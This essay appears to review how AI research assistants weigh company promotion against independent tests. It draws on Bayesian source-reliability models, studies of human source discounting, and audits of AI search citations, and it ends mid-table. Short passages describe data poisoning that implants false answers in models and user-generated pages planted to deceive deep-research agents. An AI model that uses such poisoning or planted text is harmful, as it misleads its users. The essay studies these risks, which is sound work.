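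Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, made a general objection of this kind, that an unreliable source may be systematically biased rather than random. The dispute matters because Bovens and Hartmann had found that two reports from one source can be better evidence than agreement between two independent sources, contrary to what most people assume. In one of their numerical cases, two positive reports from a single instrument raised the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one from each of two instruments raised it only to 77%. The instruments were probably unreliable, but an unreliable one would seldom give a positive reading, so a second positive reading from the same instrument was good evidence that it worked.

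Promotion is the opposite case, because an unreliable company nearly always says its technology works. Under Bovens and Hartmann's formula, independent sources are better whenever an unreliable source would say yes at least half the time. Claveau found that treating unreliable sources as biased also restored the advantage of varied evidence. Philosophers still disagree about the general rule, and *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) models sources that are neither perfect nor useless. But the exceptions to the rule don't support counting a company's press releases.

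Bovens and Hartmann also proved that a second favourable report from the same source can lower belief if it concerns a different feature. For the company above, suppose a real breakthrough in batteries would have a 30% chance of delivering each of two advertised features, while an ordinary battery would have a 10% chance. The company's first claim raises belief in a breakthrough from 10% to 10.3%, and its second lowers it to 10.1%. The drop is tiny, but the longer list of features isn't more evidence, because it makes the company look more like one that would claim any feature, true or not.

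### Sources that partly share an origin

Most real pages fall somewhere between exact copies and fully independent reports. Suppose ten reporters cover the announcement, each working alone. Each has a 10% chance of running a test like the laboratory's and publishing only if the product passes. Otherwise, the reporter repeats the press release. Ten articles would then raise belief in the claim from 12% to about 22%, because one of the reporters may have checked it.

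An assistant can do better than that by opening the articles. If none of them describes a test, they add nothing and belief goes back to 12%. If one does, that article raises belief to 51%, and the other nine still add nothing.

Tests can share an origin too. VTT's reports on Donut Lab's battery all describe cells that Donut Lab supplied, so if those cells were unrepresentative, every report would be affected. If a company with a non-working product had a 20% chance of being able to supply special samples that passed any test, the combined likelihood ratio could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5, however many tests those samples passed. Belief that started at 12% could not rise above about 40%. One independent test of a unit bought in a shop, with the ratio of 8 from the earlier example, would be stronger evidence than a hundred tests of samples that the company picked. The 20% is illustrative,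 not an estimate for Donut Lab.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe a shortcut that an assistant could easily take. After each report, a reader revises both belief in the claim and trust in the source, then starts from the new values for the next report. This ignores the connection that the first report created between the two. As a result, some evidence gets the wrong weight, and the conclusion can depend on the order in which the reports arrive. The correct method considers all the reports from a source together. An assistant that reads pages one by one would therefore need to record where each claim came from and review that record before drawing a conclusion.

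### When a company's claim carries weight

A company's claim is strong evidence when the company would be unlikely to make it if it were false. The company often knows more about its product than anyone else, so the usual reason to doubt its claim is its motive, not its knowledge. That reason is weaker when a false claim would hurt the company.

A warranty is a good example. Suppose that 60% of companies with a working battery would promise a full refund if it failed within ten years, but only 10% of companies with a bad one would. A company with a working battery is then six times as likely to make the promise, so the promise raises belief that the battery works from 10% to 40%, far more than the bare announcement did. The promise is much weaker evidence from a start-up that could be bankrupt before the refunds fall due. Legal liability works the same way, since a statement that could lead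 to a fraud case is better evidence than a slogan too vague to prove false.

Spending is good evidence for a claim when the people who spend the money know whether the claim is true and would lose the money if it weren't. Theranos's investors had not tested its machines, so their spending showed only that they believed the company.

Precise figures are useful mainly because someone can check them. Donut Lab's two main claims, about energy density and lifespan, are equally precise, but a laboratory can check the first within days, while the second would take years to test. A false lifespan figure might not hurt the company until long after it had raised money and sold batteries. An assistant should give more weight to the claim that an outsider could disprove quickly, especially if the company makes samples easy to get.

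A company's admissions of fault, such as OpenAI's warning that deep research might confuse rumour with authoritative information, deserve more weight than its other claims. Suppose a company with such a flaw would admit it 20% of the time, and a company without it would announce it 1% of the time, out of caution. The admission would then be 20 times as likely if the flaw were real. Companies sometimes admit a small fault to make a larger claim more believable, so an admission is good evidence of the fault but no evidence for anything else on the page.

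An assistant can also be too cynical. A company is at least as likely to announce success when its product works as when it doesn't, so a plain announcement can be nearly worthless as evidence but should not count against the product. Lowering the estimate that the product works because a page is promotional is a mistake, though a much smaller one than counting the page forty times.

### When missing tests are evidence

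Failing to find an independent test is also evidence, and it counts for more the more surprising that absence would be if the product worked. Suppose a product has been on sale for five years, and a thorough search would have a 70% chance of finding a favourable independent test if the product worked and a 5% chance if it didn't. Finding none is then 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32, times as likely if the product works as if it doesn't, which lowers a 10% belief that it works to about 3%.

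For a product launched three months ago, those chances might be 3% and 0.5%. Finding nothing would then lower belief only from 10% to 9.8%.

Finding no tests is also weaker evidence when the search was poor. If the assistant stopped searching early and would have missed half of the existing tests, finding none for the five-year-old product should lower belief only to about 7%.

The 70% is probably too high for many technologies, given how long Epic's first sepsis model went without an independent validation. An assistant should ask whether outsiders had the access, money and motive to test a product before treating a lack of independent results as a bad sign. If the terms of sale forbid testing, that lack is less informative, but the terms are themselves a warning sign because the company chose them.

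A company's silence can be stronger evidence than its claims. In the original example, a company fails to announce success 5% of the time if its product works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Silence therefore has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers belief from 10% to under 3%, a bigger change than the two-point rise from an announcement. In practice, readers can look for figures that a company would be expected to publish but hasn't. No battery maker can complete 100,000 cycles in a year, but 1,000 cycles at VTT's fast rate would take less than three weeks. If a company had owned working cells for a year and still couldn't show results from a test even that long, readers would have a reason for doubt.

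### Interested critics

Claims by rivals and short sellers should be discounted in the same way. For example, the Svolt chairman said that Donut Lab's energy density was impossible. If a competitor would say this with probability 0.90 when the claim was false and 0.75 when it was true, the denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.83 and lowers belief in the claim from 10% to 8.5%. An assistant that found the remark in forty articles and counted each as separate evidence would lower that probability to less than one in ten thousand, making the same error in the other direction.

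The discount applies to the critic's opinion, not to any checkable documents the critic publishes. Praise from a rival would be much stronger evidence than criticism, since a rival has little reason to invent praise.

### How people treat interested and repeated sources

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an experiment in which people at first discounted sources they distrusted. Yale history students read short articles on four disputed topics, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. All students read the same text on the submarine, but some saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Almost 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, against about 1% for Pravda.

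Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which students moved toward the article's position was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students learned the facts equally well from both. Four weeks later, the difference in opinion had disappeared, as agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source unless something reminded them.

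The study was small. Only 61 of the 223 students attended all three sessions, and on one topic, the future of cinemas, the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive from the start. Every article named a source, so the results can't show whether trust added to the effect or distrust reduced it. The delayed result is still a useful warning for designers of research assistants, because an assistant that condenses pages into notes and drops the company's name could likewise lose track of a claim's source, and do so within minutes.

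Repetition seems to be harder for people to discount. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments with 240 people each. In the first, two groups read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve and one predicting that it wouldn't. The four optimistic articles each cited a different expert in one group's version and the same expert in the other's. A third group read one article on each side.

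People who read four articles citing four experts were 15 points more confident than the third group on a 100-point scale. People who read four articles citing one expert were 13 points more confident than the third group, and the 2-point difference was not statistically significant. The people in the one-expert group had noticed the repetition, since they could pick out the expert's name afterwards at well above chance.

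A reader might reasonably think that four journalists chose the same expert because that expert was the best. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing the articles with essays by students, who could not have checked the facts, and the result barely changed. It may still explain part of the effect, since students could also have picked the most convincing source. But it hardly applies to a product launch, where writers quote the company because it is the company's product.

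In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or all cited the same one. Half chose different sources. Even these people did not believe the articles with different sources significantly more when they read them, but the gap was 6 points and each group had only about 40 people, so a modest discount for the shared source could have gone undetected. People distinguished the two cases much better when the claim was a simple eyewitness report of a bear at a school. Four reports from different witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four reports tracing back to one witness raised it by only 4. A claim that a battery will last for decades is much more like the economic forecast than the eyewitness report.

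Other researchers have found that people can discount claims that share an origin if someone points this out. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) told 100 people, most of whom thought a stock-market crash unlikely, that one economist after another was certain it would happen. The first prediction increased people's belief in the crash and reduced their trust in the economist, as Bovens and Hartmann's model implies. Trust recovered as more economists agreed. When people then learned that all the economists had attended the same school, belief and trust fell, especially if the school was bad.

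In a second experiment, 51 people who were told that the economists shared a school, but not how good it was, also became less confident, while the 49 who were told that the schools were different did not. But Madsen and colleagues mentioned the school immediately before asking for a new estimate, and search results don't include such a reminder. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* reports a related finding: psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai and her team reduced the illusion by telling people how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. Researchers have since studied how language models respond to motives and repetition.

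### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers habitually check what a website says about itself against other sources. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One site, minimumwage.com, carried an article arguing that paying Danish wages in the United States would raise food prices and reduce employment. The site named its parent as the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit that said it sponsored "nonpartisan research". Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels, had created both the site and the institute.

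All ten fact-checkers traced the site to Berman, in under three and a half minutes on average. Six of the historians and 40% of the students also did, but took about twice as long. The fact-checkers left the article after an average of 37 seconds and opened new tabs to see what others had written about the organization, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Most of the historians and students stayed on the site and judged it by its contents.

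Leaving the page didn't always help. One historian searched for the site's name and got a full page of results from the organization she was investigating. The same can easily happen to someone who searches for a new product by name. One fact-checker skipped the first four results for the institute and opened an entry from a site that tracks front groups, then found confirmation in a radio interview with a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute's address.

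Features that make a page look reliable, such as references, can mislead experienced readers. In one study, 60% of the students judged the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group with a few hundred members, more reliable than the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000. Seven of the ten historians in the study commented on the references at the end of the College's article, and several saw them as a reason to trust it. A company's white paper can also have references, along with an abstract and a doctor's name.

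In another task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure in California. One fact-checker applied the discount to both sides. She skipped the pages of the group that backed the lawsuit and a site run by a teachers' union that opposed it, and used Wikipedia and the Washington Post instead. This took her 50 seconds. A student got the same correct answer from the union's site in 34 seconds, without commenting on who ran it. If the site had been wrong, the student would probably have repeated the error.

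Wineburg and McGrew's samples were small, and all the topics were social or political. Their scoring of the minimum-wage task also gave full marks for identifying Berman, so the fact-checkers' high scores show that lateral reading quickly reveals who is behind a page, but not that it improves judgements about wages. A reader who discovers that the restaurant lobby is behind the article knows to give it a likelihood ratio near 1, but still needs an independent study to learn whether higher wages would raise food prices.

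## What the assistant learned in training and what its search returns

A company's claim can reach an assistant's answer from press releases and articles in the model's training text, or from a page that the assistant's search returns. The assistant can check the claim only if its searches return pages from someone other than the company.

### How often a claim appears in training

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so a statement that appears a thousand times shapes it more than one that appears once. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured this effect with false statements about familiar facts in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on text about 52 facts, written in the style of news, forums, encyclopedias and social media. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible false one, and the researchers varied the share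 of false statements.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more they gave it over 55% of the time, with the largest model reaching about 64%. Asked what hockey players hit, one model that had answered "puck" began to answer "ball". The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly swapped one answer for the other and did not become less sure. (The paper's abstract puts the figure at over 55% for anything from 50% false statements upwards, which the detailed results contradict.)

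The change was also sudden. When the text contained only false statements, the models' preferences shifted noticeably after about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a novel.

These percentages don't apply to a commercial assistant. The extra training text contained only the 52 facts, whereas a press release is a tiny part of the text used to train a large model. The finding about shares is more useful. For a new product, the company and people repeating its claims may have written nearly all the text about it, because hardly anyone publishes a page saying that a battery's lifespan is untested. The company then has close to a 100% share without deceiving anyone or outnumbering any critics.

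Churina and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that a model gave to true and false answers, using log p(true) − log p(false), which turns negative when the model gives the false answer a higher probability. This measure shifted more for common, concrete facts than for specialized ones. That is some evidence that obscure technical claims are not the easiest to implant, even though a model presumably has less firm knowledge to contradict them. But all 52 facts had well-established answers, so the experiment can't show how a model treats a claim about a product absent from its training data.

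Developers usually remove near-identical documents from training text. That would remove word-for-word reprints of a press release, but probably not articles that reword it.

A model might instead learn during training which kinds of text to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) used one random string of characters to mark statements that helped a model answer questions correctly, and another to mark statements that didn't. In later training, the model made more use of new statements marked with the helpful string. So a model can learn to absorb less from an unreliable source, at least when the source has a clear and consistent label. Press releases have no such label, and the same newspaper may print a rewritten announcement one day and an investigation the next. The experiment doesn't show whether a model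 trained on ordinary web text learns to tell the two apart.

### Familiar names

Researchers have more evidence about how training affects which companies an assistant mentions. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity Sonar 80 shopping questions for the Italian market, covering sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. They repeated each question with web search on and off, and with and without a short description of the buyer, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

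A brand that people searched for ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 with the assistant's web search off and 0.89 more with it on. The difference of 0.02 could easily be chance (95% interval −0.03 to 0.07), so web access did not measurably weaken the advantage of popular brands. Describing the buyer's budget and circumstances did weaken it somewhat, perhaps because the assistant then had to match brands to a need.

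It is tempting to conclude that the models ignored their search results and answered from memory, but other results in the same audit make that unlikely. When GPT-5.5 searched, 95.5% of the brands it mentioned appeared in at least one page that it had retrieved, and answers based on similar searches also named similar brands. A better explanation is that the training text and the search results both come from a web that has more pages about popular brands. (For Gemini there is also a duller reason, since it searched in only 44% of the answers for which it could.)

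Memory can also affect what the assistant searches for. Of the most popular travel brands that GPT-5.5 went on to mention, 45% were already in its first search, before it had seen any results. For the least popular brands, the figure was 7%.

In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. That page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented brand and product. Swapping one real brand for a more popular one made no significant difference, but even a little-known real brand did better than an invented one. A start-up that appears after a model's training ended is in much the same position as the invented brand, so this bias would favour established battery makers over a company like Donut Lab, regardless of whose battery works.

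A familiar brand name can also make a model less likely to choose a product. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked the small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini to choose the best three of five products from descriptions of equal length. When they revealed the brand names, the internet provider Spectrum's share of places in ChatGPT's top three fell by 33 percentage points, while Google Fiber's rose by 12. Even when they told the model that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information, the same description reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

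All these experiments concern recommendations. A model that readily recommends a famous carmaker might still treat that company's claims about a new battery as unproven, but none of the experiments tested this.

Search results should matter more for subjects the model learned little about in training. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking GPT-4o, now an old model, to rank well-known products such as family cars and little-known services such as Toronto law firms. On average, 16% of the names in its rankings of popular products appeared in none of the search snippets the researchers gave it. When they swapped two names throughout the snippets, items moved by an average of 2.6 places in the popular rankings and 4.6 in the obscure ones.

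Chen and colleagues conclude that the model follows the retrieved text closely when it has little knowledge of its own. But shuffling the snippets alone moved items by 2.3 and 4.2 places, nearly as much as swapping the names, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. GPT-4o's rankings of obscure subjects may have been unstable rather than based on what the snippets said. Telling it to use only the snippets cut the effect of shuffling on those rankings to about half a place.

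### How a question becomes a search

An assistant rarely searches for the user's exact words. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about US home internet to ChatGPT's developer interface, which lists the searches and the pages they return. The model, GPT-5.4 nano, turned each question into about four short queries and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. When it already associated a brand with the question, it included that brand in its queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. Gemini stayed closer to the original question and seldom added a brand.

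Two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages. One failed search for an independent test is therefore poor evidence that none exists, even if the assistant didn't stop searching early.

The wording matters because search systems favour pages that resemble the query. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages on the same website, citations were 15.5% higher for each standard deviation increase in how closely a paragraph on the page matched the questions. They also compared questions for which an assistant cited a page with questions for which it didn't. In 88% of comparisons, the page more closely matched the question for which it was cited.

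A company can benefit from this without trying, because it chose the words that people use for its product. If an assistant looks for outside evidence by searching for "Donut Lab independent test", the closest match may well be the company's own announcement, *Independent test confirms energy density of Donut Battery*. The title of VTT's report doesn't include "independent". A query that repeats "100,000 cycles" would similarly favour the announcement and the articles that quote it.

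Battery researchers are more likely to write about "capacity retention", the share of its original capacity that a cell keeps after a given number of cycles. Searching for solid-state cells and capacity retention without the company's name would probably find measurements of other batteries, which the assistant needs to judge how plausible the claim is. Searching for the laboratory's name might find the report itself. Chen and Koudas did not compare company wording with technical wording, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but running both kinds of query takes very little effort.

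### Which pages the assistant reads and cites

For each question, ChatGPT's searches returned 26 pages on average, and it cited three. All 22,315 addresses it cited came from those search results. If the searches miss a test report, the assistant may still mention the test from its training data, but it will have no page to cite.

ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Some of this gap exists because higher-ranked pages are better, so Chen and Koudas also gave models the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source was listed first and 43% when it was listed last. Gemini's model cited it equally often in every position.

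Among pages with the same rank, those on companies' own websites had 1.71 times the odds of being cited, which would raise a 12% chance to about 19%. Comparison pages and Reddit threads had much lower odds. Preferring the original source makes sense for a price or a specification, which the company knows best, but when the question is whether the product works, this preference favours the seller.

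Assistants also tend to cite recent pages. In consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues found that the median age of cited pages with a known date was about two to three months for Claude, GPT-4o and Perplexity, compared with just over four months for Google's results. This helps when a newer test replaces an older one, as with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. But it can also favor company material over independent tests, because a company can publish something every week, while a laboratory usually publishes a test once.

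A reader who repeats the search on Google may not see what the assistant saw. Google's top 50 results for ChatGPT's own queries omitted 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, although about half of those pages came from websites that did appear there.

Much of the advice companies buy about AI search seems to miss these steps. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or placing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. Consultants often recommend adding lists of frequently asked questions, summary boxes and machine-readable labels. Pages with these features did get more citations, but the advantage disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website, because popular websites use the features more. Monaco and colleagues also found that rewriting a page in a recommended style, without changing its facts, improved its rank by only 0.02 places.

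### Why the audits of sources disagree

Several groups have counted how many citations go to companies, and their main results seem incompatible. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, found that AI search overwhelmingly favors "earned" media, the marketing term for pages that others publish about a company. Chen and colleagues found that companies' own pages made up 52 to 68% of citations for some questions. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, found that 2.9% of 149,912 citations went to the brand in question and 75.2% went to other companies.

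| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Chen | "Best of" rankings, US, GPT-4o | Earned media: 92.1% for electronics, 81.9% for cars, 72.7% for software |
| Chen and colleagues | Comparing electronics, several assistants | Earned media: 59–86% |
| Chen and colleagues | Buying electronics, several assistants | Company pages: 52–68% |
| Chen and Koudas | US home internet | Internet providers' pages: 64.3% for ChatGPT, 16.8% for Gemini |
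| Kumar | Questions in the markets of 102 tracked brands | Tracked brand's own pages: 2.9%; other companies' pages: 75.2% |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. An answer about home batteries might have ten citations: one to the manufacturer whose visibility an auditor is tracking, six to rival manufacturers and installers, two to magazines and one to a YouTube video. Under Kumar's definitions, 10% of the citations go to the brand and 60% to other companies. Chen and Chen would count both groups as "brand", for a total of 70%. From the same answer, one auditor could correctly report that the manufacturer's own site hardly matters and another that company pages dominate.

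For a reader worried about promotion, Kumar's two groups belong together, which makes about 78%, because rivals have products to sell too.

The type of question also strongly affects the share of company pages among an assistant's sources. The clearest evidence is a pair of results from Chen and colleagues, who used the same assistants, product field and definitions for both types of question. Magazines publish articles on the best headphones under $200, but Apple's website is a good source for someone asking where to buy a particular pair of Apple earphones. A high share of company pages for purchase questions therefore doesn't show that the assistant failed to separate promotional claims from verified ones.

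Assistants also differ in the sources they cite. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT and Gemini the same questions and found that the share of citations to internet providers differed almost fourfold. ChatGPT cited about two pages per answer and Gemini about ten, many of them on Reddit.

These factors probably don't explain the whole gap between Kumar's 78% and the low company shares in Chen and Chen's rankings. More than half of Kumar's 102 brands were small or niche, and most small software companies don't have a large review press covering them, as phones and cars do. The distinction between a company and a publisher is also unclear. Chen and Chen count NerdWallet, a business that compares financial products, as earned media, but another auditor might reasonably call it a company.

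Some of the auditors have interests of their own. Kumar works for Ranqo, which sells brands a service that measures their visibility in AI answers and drafts content to improve it. The finding that small brands rarely appear in AI answers is good for that business. It may still be accurate, and Chen and Koudas also found that vendors received about half of all citations in a market of small software companies. But Chen and Koudas took their questions from users of a monitoring platform that they run. Three of the papers in this comparison come from overlapping authors at the University of Toronto, so they should count as fewer than three independent confirmations.

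### Why earned coverage doesn't mean a test

The audits sort pages by who owns the website and don't record whether the writer or anyone quoted tested the technology. Chen and Chen give forbes.com as an example of earned media, and Forbes was among the outlets that had covered Theranos by January 2015. An audit that month of an AI answer about the company could have counted every citation as earned media even if none contained an independent test.

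Some earned media do test products. Consumer Reports, which buys the products it reviews, was among the sites that Claude cited most often for cars. But the category also includes a magazine that rewrites a press release, or a list of the "best" products whose author may have used none of them. Ranked lists were the most common format in Kumar's audit, with 21% of all citations. Kumar advises brands to get onto them because assistants reuse one list for many questions.

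The categories can also make independent evidence look promotional. If Donut Lab hosts a copy of a VTT report on its website, an audit would count the copy as a company page, even though VTT took the measurements. An assistant that avoided all company websites would miss the best available evidence about the battery's energy density.

### The same few threads and videos

Deep research systems also cite pages written by users, such as Reddit threads and YouTube videos, which may seem independent of both companies and the press. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often this happens, using 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel an internet contract. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but only 3 of 748 (0.4%) in OpenAI's.

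In three open-source systems, user-written pages made up 17 to 23% of everything retrieved, and the same ones appeared repeatedly. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Gemini Deep Research cited another video 19 times across its reports on cancelling a contract with the provider Xfinity.

People often check an answer by asking again in different words, but the second answer adds almost nothing if both rest on the same video. Asking a different assistant may not help much either. Two of the open-source systems repeatedly retrieved 181 pages between them, and 37 of those recurred in both. A reader can check whether two answers share sources by comparing their citations, which is quicker than comparing the answers.

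Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people often ask strangers for advice, so the rates are probably higher than for most technical questions. For weight-loss supplements, the three systems found almost no recurring user-written pages. Where a few such pages dominate the search results, anyone can add to them, including a company's staff or someone planting text to deceive the assistant.

### Questions about science and technology

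Almost all this evidence comes from shopping questions. It shows that the type of question, the assistant and the search wording can each change the sources substantially, and there is no obvious reason why this wouldn't also be true of technical questions. The percentages may differ, though, because fewer independent tests may be available. A shopper asking for the best laptop can draw on dozens of reviewers who have handled the machines, but someone asking about a battery that isn't yet on sale has no such reviews to draw on. An assistant that prefers earned media would then mostly find reporters describing the announcement.

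The closest audit of technical subjects is Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. Their seven sets of questions included one on 45 computer science topics related to AI. When GPT-4o could decide for itself whether to search, it searched for 1 of 418 science questions and 64 of 160 product questions. (The paper labels these figures as percentages, but another figure in the same column is 136, so they must be counts.)

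Not searching is reasonable for a question such as "what is discrete search", whose answer has been stable for years, but it would be a serious mistake for a question about whether a new technology works. In an example from Kirsten and colleagues, GPT-4o with optional search was asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died and answered that he was still alive. An assistant relying on old training text could likewise report that nobody has tested a product after a laboratory has done so. Newer models seem to search more readily, since GPT-5.5 searched for 98% of its answers in Monaco and colleagues' study when it had the option, but those were shopping questions too.

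*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 11,500 queries, including debate questions and requests to explain scientific ideas. It compared ordinary Google results with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its results. The two AI systems were significantly less likely than ordinary search to retrieve government and educational websites. This is worrying for anyone checking a technology claim, because public laboratories and universities often publish the independent tests, as the University of Michigan did for Epic's first sepsis model.

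AI Overviews were also less likely to retrieve websites that block Google's AI crawler, the program that collects pages for its AI systems. A newspaper that sells its reporting has a reason to block the crawler, while a company promoting a product wants as many readers as possible. Blocking could therefore make promotional pages a larger share of the results, though Grossman and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

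None of these audits asked an assistant whether a technology works and then checked whether it had found the independent test. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could use claims that outsiders have already tested, such as the accuracy of Epic's two sepsis models, and ask about each one twice, once in the company's words and once in neutral technical terms. They could then record whether the searches returned the test, how high it ranked and whether the assistant opened it. They should include claims that passed as well as those that failed, because an assistant that found only the failures would also mislead its readers.

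## Whether models discount sources with something to sell

If the search returns both the laboratory's report and the company's announcement, the assistant has to decide how much weight to give each. A careful reader would consider what each author stands to gain. Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for discounting a speaker's claims according to the speaker's motives and competence. Early research on how language models weigh web pages could not test for vigilance because the researchers left out who wrote each page.

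### Judging a page by its text

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage arguing yes and one arguing no, told it to use only those two passages, and recorded which side its answer took. They repeated this with many pairs and calculated each passage's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

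For most of the models, the passages that most closely matched the question won. Adding one line saying that the text was about the question substantially raised a passage's win rate. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone either made no difference or lowered the win rate. A company that uses the same words as its customers would benefit from this preference for close matches, as it does when an assistant searches.

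Ignoring references is not always a mistake, since references also misled the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study. The larger limitation is that Wan and colleagues withheld each page's address and date, so the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, could learn about a source only from the passage itself. One sample passage, from a Reuters article, quotes two trade associations for sweeteners and beverages attacking the agency that was about to list aspartame as a possible carcinogen. The experiment didn't measure whether the models noticed, as a vigilant reader would, that the objections came from industry groups.

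### Naming the source

Later researchers put the source back in. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented people, buildings, products and other things, so that no model could know the right answer from training. They showed a model two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was correct. They then repeated the question with a made-up source attached to each table. Their measure of preference is the resulting change in the model's answer:

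source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Schuster and colleagues measured how strongly 13 open models from four families prefer one source over another when the sources' tables conflict. If a model gives the answer in table A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when a government agency supplies table A and a social media user supplies table B, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

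Every model preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals (named people or social media users). Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Between sources of the same type, all the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Most models seldom chose "can't be answered" when offered it, although they had little information besides the source.

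Repetition reversed this ranking. When the government's table appeared once and a social media user's table appeared twice, every model switched to the user's answer, with an average shift of 30 points. When two different users each posted that table, the shift was 34 points. But when the table appeared once under both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept the government's answer. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and very little to the number of people behind it.

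Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced table against a government one from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Training had used only newspapers and named people as sources, so the improvement extended to source types the model hadn't seen in training, though only with the same simple tables.

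None of the four source types was a company describing its own product. The invented items included products and organizations, so the researchers could have attributed a product's table to its manufacturer and the conflicting table to a testing laboratory. The experiment doesn't show whether a company would rank with the institutions, because it has an official name and often a large following, or last, because it is selling something.

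### Whether the speaker gains

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether models consider a source's motives. It first tests whether they distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated numbers of coloured dots in a game, then saw another player's estimate, labelled either as advice or as an answer the model had secretly observed. Both models shifted their estimates further toward the secretly observed answer, as people do, and shifted less when the other player was a competitor.

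The second experiment varied the motive. Someone recommended an option in finance, real estate or medicine, and the models knew how close the recommender was to the listener and how much the recommender would earn. Wu and colleagues compared the models' opinions with those of a rational listener, who assumes that the speaker chooses words to increase a mixture of two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

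The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener infers the product's quality from the recommendation. A selfish speaker who earns $1,000 for recommending a product would do so even if it were bad, so the recommendation is very weak evidence of quality, whereas a friend who earns nothing would recommend mainly good products. The listener is again applying the likelihood ratio, using the speaker's motive to estimate how probable the praise would be if the product were bad.

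The researchers asked each model, in separate conversations, how much it trusted each speaker, how attractive the payment was and how good the product seemed. They used the answers about trust and payment to calculate what a rational listener would think of the product, then correlated that with the model's opinion of it. A correlation of 1 means the model's opinions followed its judgements about motive perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

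The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The researchers tested a plain prompt and a version with an added sentence, in which they asked the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, especially the channel's intentions and incentives.

| Model | Controlled recommendations | Sponsored videos, plain prompt | Sponsored videos, prompt about motives |
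|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
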